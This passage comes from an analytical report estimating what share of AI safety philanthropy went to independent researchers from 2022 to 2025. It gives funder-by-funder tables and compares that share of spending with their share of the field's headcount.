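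- **Lightspeed and SFF:** The low value for 2023 leaves out the four largest Lightspeed grants, which may have paid for teams, and the high value includes all the doubtful rows. For 2025, the low value is the money for SFF's three named researchers, and the high value adds the Eisenstat Research Program. SFF's tables for 2022 and 2024 are uncounted, so the high values assume 2% of its grants, the same share as in 2025.
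- **Manifund:** The low values are the sampled grants in 2023 and 2025, and 12% of AI safety grants in 2024. The high values are about a third of the relevant money, after taking out AISTOF's grants in 2025.

| Year | Total | LTFF | Lightspeed and SFF | Manifund | Sum for individuals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $119 million | $2.06–3.30 million | $0–0.36 million | none | $2.06–3.66 million | 1.7–3.1% |
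| 2023 | $82 million | $1.94–3.10 million | $0.86–2.48 million | $0.06–0.50 million | $2.86–6.08 million | 3.5–7.4% |
| 2024 | $101 million | $1.19–2.85 million | $0–0.40 million | $0.18–0.50 million | $1.37–3.75 million | 1.4–3.7% |
| 2025 | $566 million | $0.26–1.58 million | $0.70–1.29 million | $0.17–1.42 million | $1.13–4.29 million | 0.2–0.8% |

The low sum for 2023, for example, consists of $1.94 million from the LTFF, $0.86 million from Lightspeed and $0.06 million from Manifund. The total of $2.86 million is 3.5% of $82 million.

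The share rose in 2023 because Lightspeed ran its only round that year and total spending was unusually low. FTX had collapsed, and Open Philanthropy gave relatively little in AI grants. If the 2022 total was $175 million, that year's share would be 1.2–2.1% and the rise would be steeper.

The estimates for 2025 depend much less on the total. Even with the smallest total, the $367 million from four funders, the high estimate would be only 1.2%. The estimates depend much more on what Manifund's other donors funded, since regrantors gave only a minority of the $6 million.

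These figures exclude the LTFF's private grants. If those went to the same kinds of people as the public ones, including them would raise the LTFF's amounts for 2022 and early 2023 by about 12%, too little to change the overall result.

### Money from other funders

Several other programmes have paid individuals, and some may have been larger than the LTFF. The yearly totals already include most of their money, listed under a foundation or organisation, so counting it as funding for individuals would raise their share without raising the total much.

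Coefficient's career development and transition funding is probably the largest. According to the earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the programme paid for graduate school, internships and independent study, and promised decisions within six weeks. It covered other catastrophic risks as well as AI. Coefficient handed it to BlueDot in September 2026.

No yearly total for Coefficient's career grants seems to be public. Its two fund lists contain 232 grants for 2025, averaging almost $1.8 million, so they probably don't list dozens of small career grants individually. Coefficient may group these grants together or leave them out. BlueDot's first 84 career grants, worth $5.3 million, give a rough sense of scale. If Coefficient had given that amount each year, it would have spent more on individuals than the LTFF and Manifund did. But much of this money would belong only in the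 broad count, and grants for graduate school belong in neither count.

OpenAI launched the $10 million *Superalignment Fast Grants* programme with Eric Schmidt to fund research on keeping superhuman AI systems aligned and safe. It offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers, including people who had never worked on alignment. Graduate students could get a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research. The counting rule excludes those students but would include the individual researchers, though their number wasn't known when OpenAI announced the programme. Ten grants of the minimum size would come to $1 million, or 1% of the 2024 total.

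Fellowship programmes are the third source. Some, like MATS, have supported researchers in continuing their projects after the programme ended. If the LTFF pays for those extra months, the grant appears under the researcher's name, but if the programme pays, the money appears in the totals as a grant to the programme, even though the work may be the same. At the LTFF's median rate of $6,700 a month, six months costs about $40,000, so 50 such stipends would cost $2 million.

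The next table adds these three amounts to the estimates. The amounts only illustrate scale, because none of the three programmes has a published total for individuals.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers, from the table above | $1.37–3.75 million | $1.13–4.29 million |
| Career grants at BlueDot's scale | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| Ten individual grants from OpenAI | $1 million | none |
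| Fifty fellowship stipends | $2 million | $2 million |
| Sum | $9.7–12.1 million | $8.4–11.6 million |
| Share of the total | 9.6–11.9% | 1.5–2.0% |

The 2024 share is therefore less certain than the 2025 share. Adding plausible amounts from three programmes would raise the 2024 share from a few percent to about a tenth, but would leave the 2025 share at 2% or less. A claim that individuals received "about 2%" of AI safety money in 2024 would thus be true only of independent researchers whom the four funds supported. For the 2025 share to reach 5%, individuals would have needed $28 million, several times what all the known small-grant programmes seem to have paid them.

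It is harder to estimate how much other funders gave to individuals. The FTX Future Fund made some grants to individuals in 2022. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations, offers career transition grants of up to $500,000 and says it has supported 200 career transitions, but it doesn't publish the amounts or the years. AISTOF's grants through Manifund averaged about $103,000 in 2025, more than most one-person stipends, though some may have gone to individuals.

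Newer programmes might raise the share from 2026. The amounts Manifund expects for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient for all catastrophic risks and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund together account for $23 million, or 1.2%. Adding Lightcone Commons and the GTR AI Safety Fund would bring this to $78 million, or 4.2%, but much of their money will go to organisations. The GTR fund is a new German fund for individuals and early-stage organisations. The smallest programmes hardly affect the share. One for research on corrigibility awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, an average of $16,500. It would need to make thousands more grants of that size to reach 5% of the total.

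### Share of money and share of people

Individual researchers made up a larger share of the field's people than of its spending. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents (one person working full-time, or two working half-time) in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. About 300 of them did technical work in 2022, and about 600 did in 2025.

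He listed organisations, estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety, and added them up. He found the organisations partly with an AI research tool and then checked their websites. The list omits almost all independent researchers, though it includes a few one-person entries, such as Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI. The comparison below therefore adds independent researchers to his count.

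In 2022 the LTFF's one-person alignment grants paid for roughly 25 to 30 researcher-years. That is 6% to 7% of the field if they are added to the count of 400 people, and 8% to 9% of technical staff if they are added to the count of 300. The same grants made up 1.7% of the spending. Funders gave about $300,000 for each person in the field, while an independent researcher cost the LTFF about $82,000 a year. AI companies paid the salaries of some people in the count, so philanthropic funding per person at a nonprofit was even higher than $300,000.

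The 2025 estimate is much rougher, ranging from about 8 to about 48 researcher-years. The low figure assumes a year each for SFF's three named researchers and the LTFF's earlier cost of $89,000 per researcher-year for the rest. The high figure is $4.29 million divided by that same cost. Individual researchers were therefore 0.7% to 4.2% of the people and received 0.2% to 0.8% of the money. In both years, their share of the people was roughly four times their share of the money.

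This gap doesn't show that independent researchers were better value for money. An organisation's budget covers offices, managers, operations staff and computing as well as salaries. McAleese found that total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, both alignment nonprofits. The philanthropic total also includes money for courses, events and political work, which employ relatively few researchers, and money that organisations will spend in later years. An independent researcher may use free office space or training that the same donors paid for under another heading. Neither measure accounts for the fact that a year of one person's time can be worth much more than a year of another's.

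The headcount also has problems. One commenter argued that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations and missed many academics who work on the same questions without calling it AI safety. Another, who works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, thought only about a quarter of the centre's 25 listed staff worked on risks from very advanced AI. The technical list also has two entries for Apart Research, one with 10 people and one with 40. Missing people would make the independent researchers' share too high, while duplicates and staff who mainly do other work would make it too low.

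These errors are probably too small to hide the trend. Organisations' staff grew from 400 to 1,100 in three years, while the LTFF's one-person grants paid for about as much research time in the year to April 2024 as in 2022. Even in the high case for 2025, which includes career changers and small teams, independent researchers made up a smaller share of the people than in 2022.
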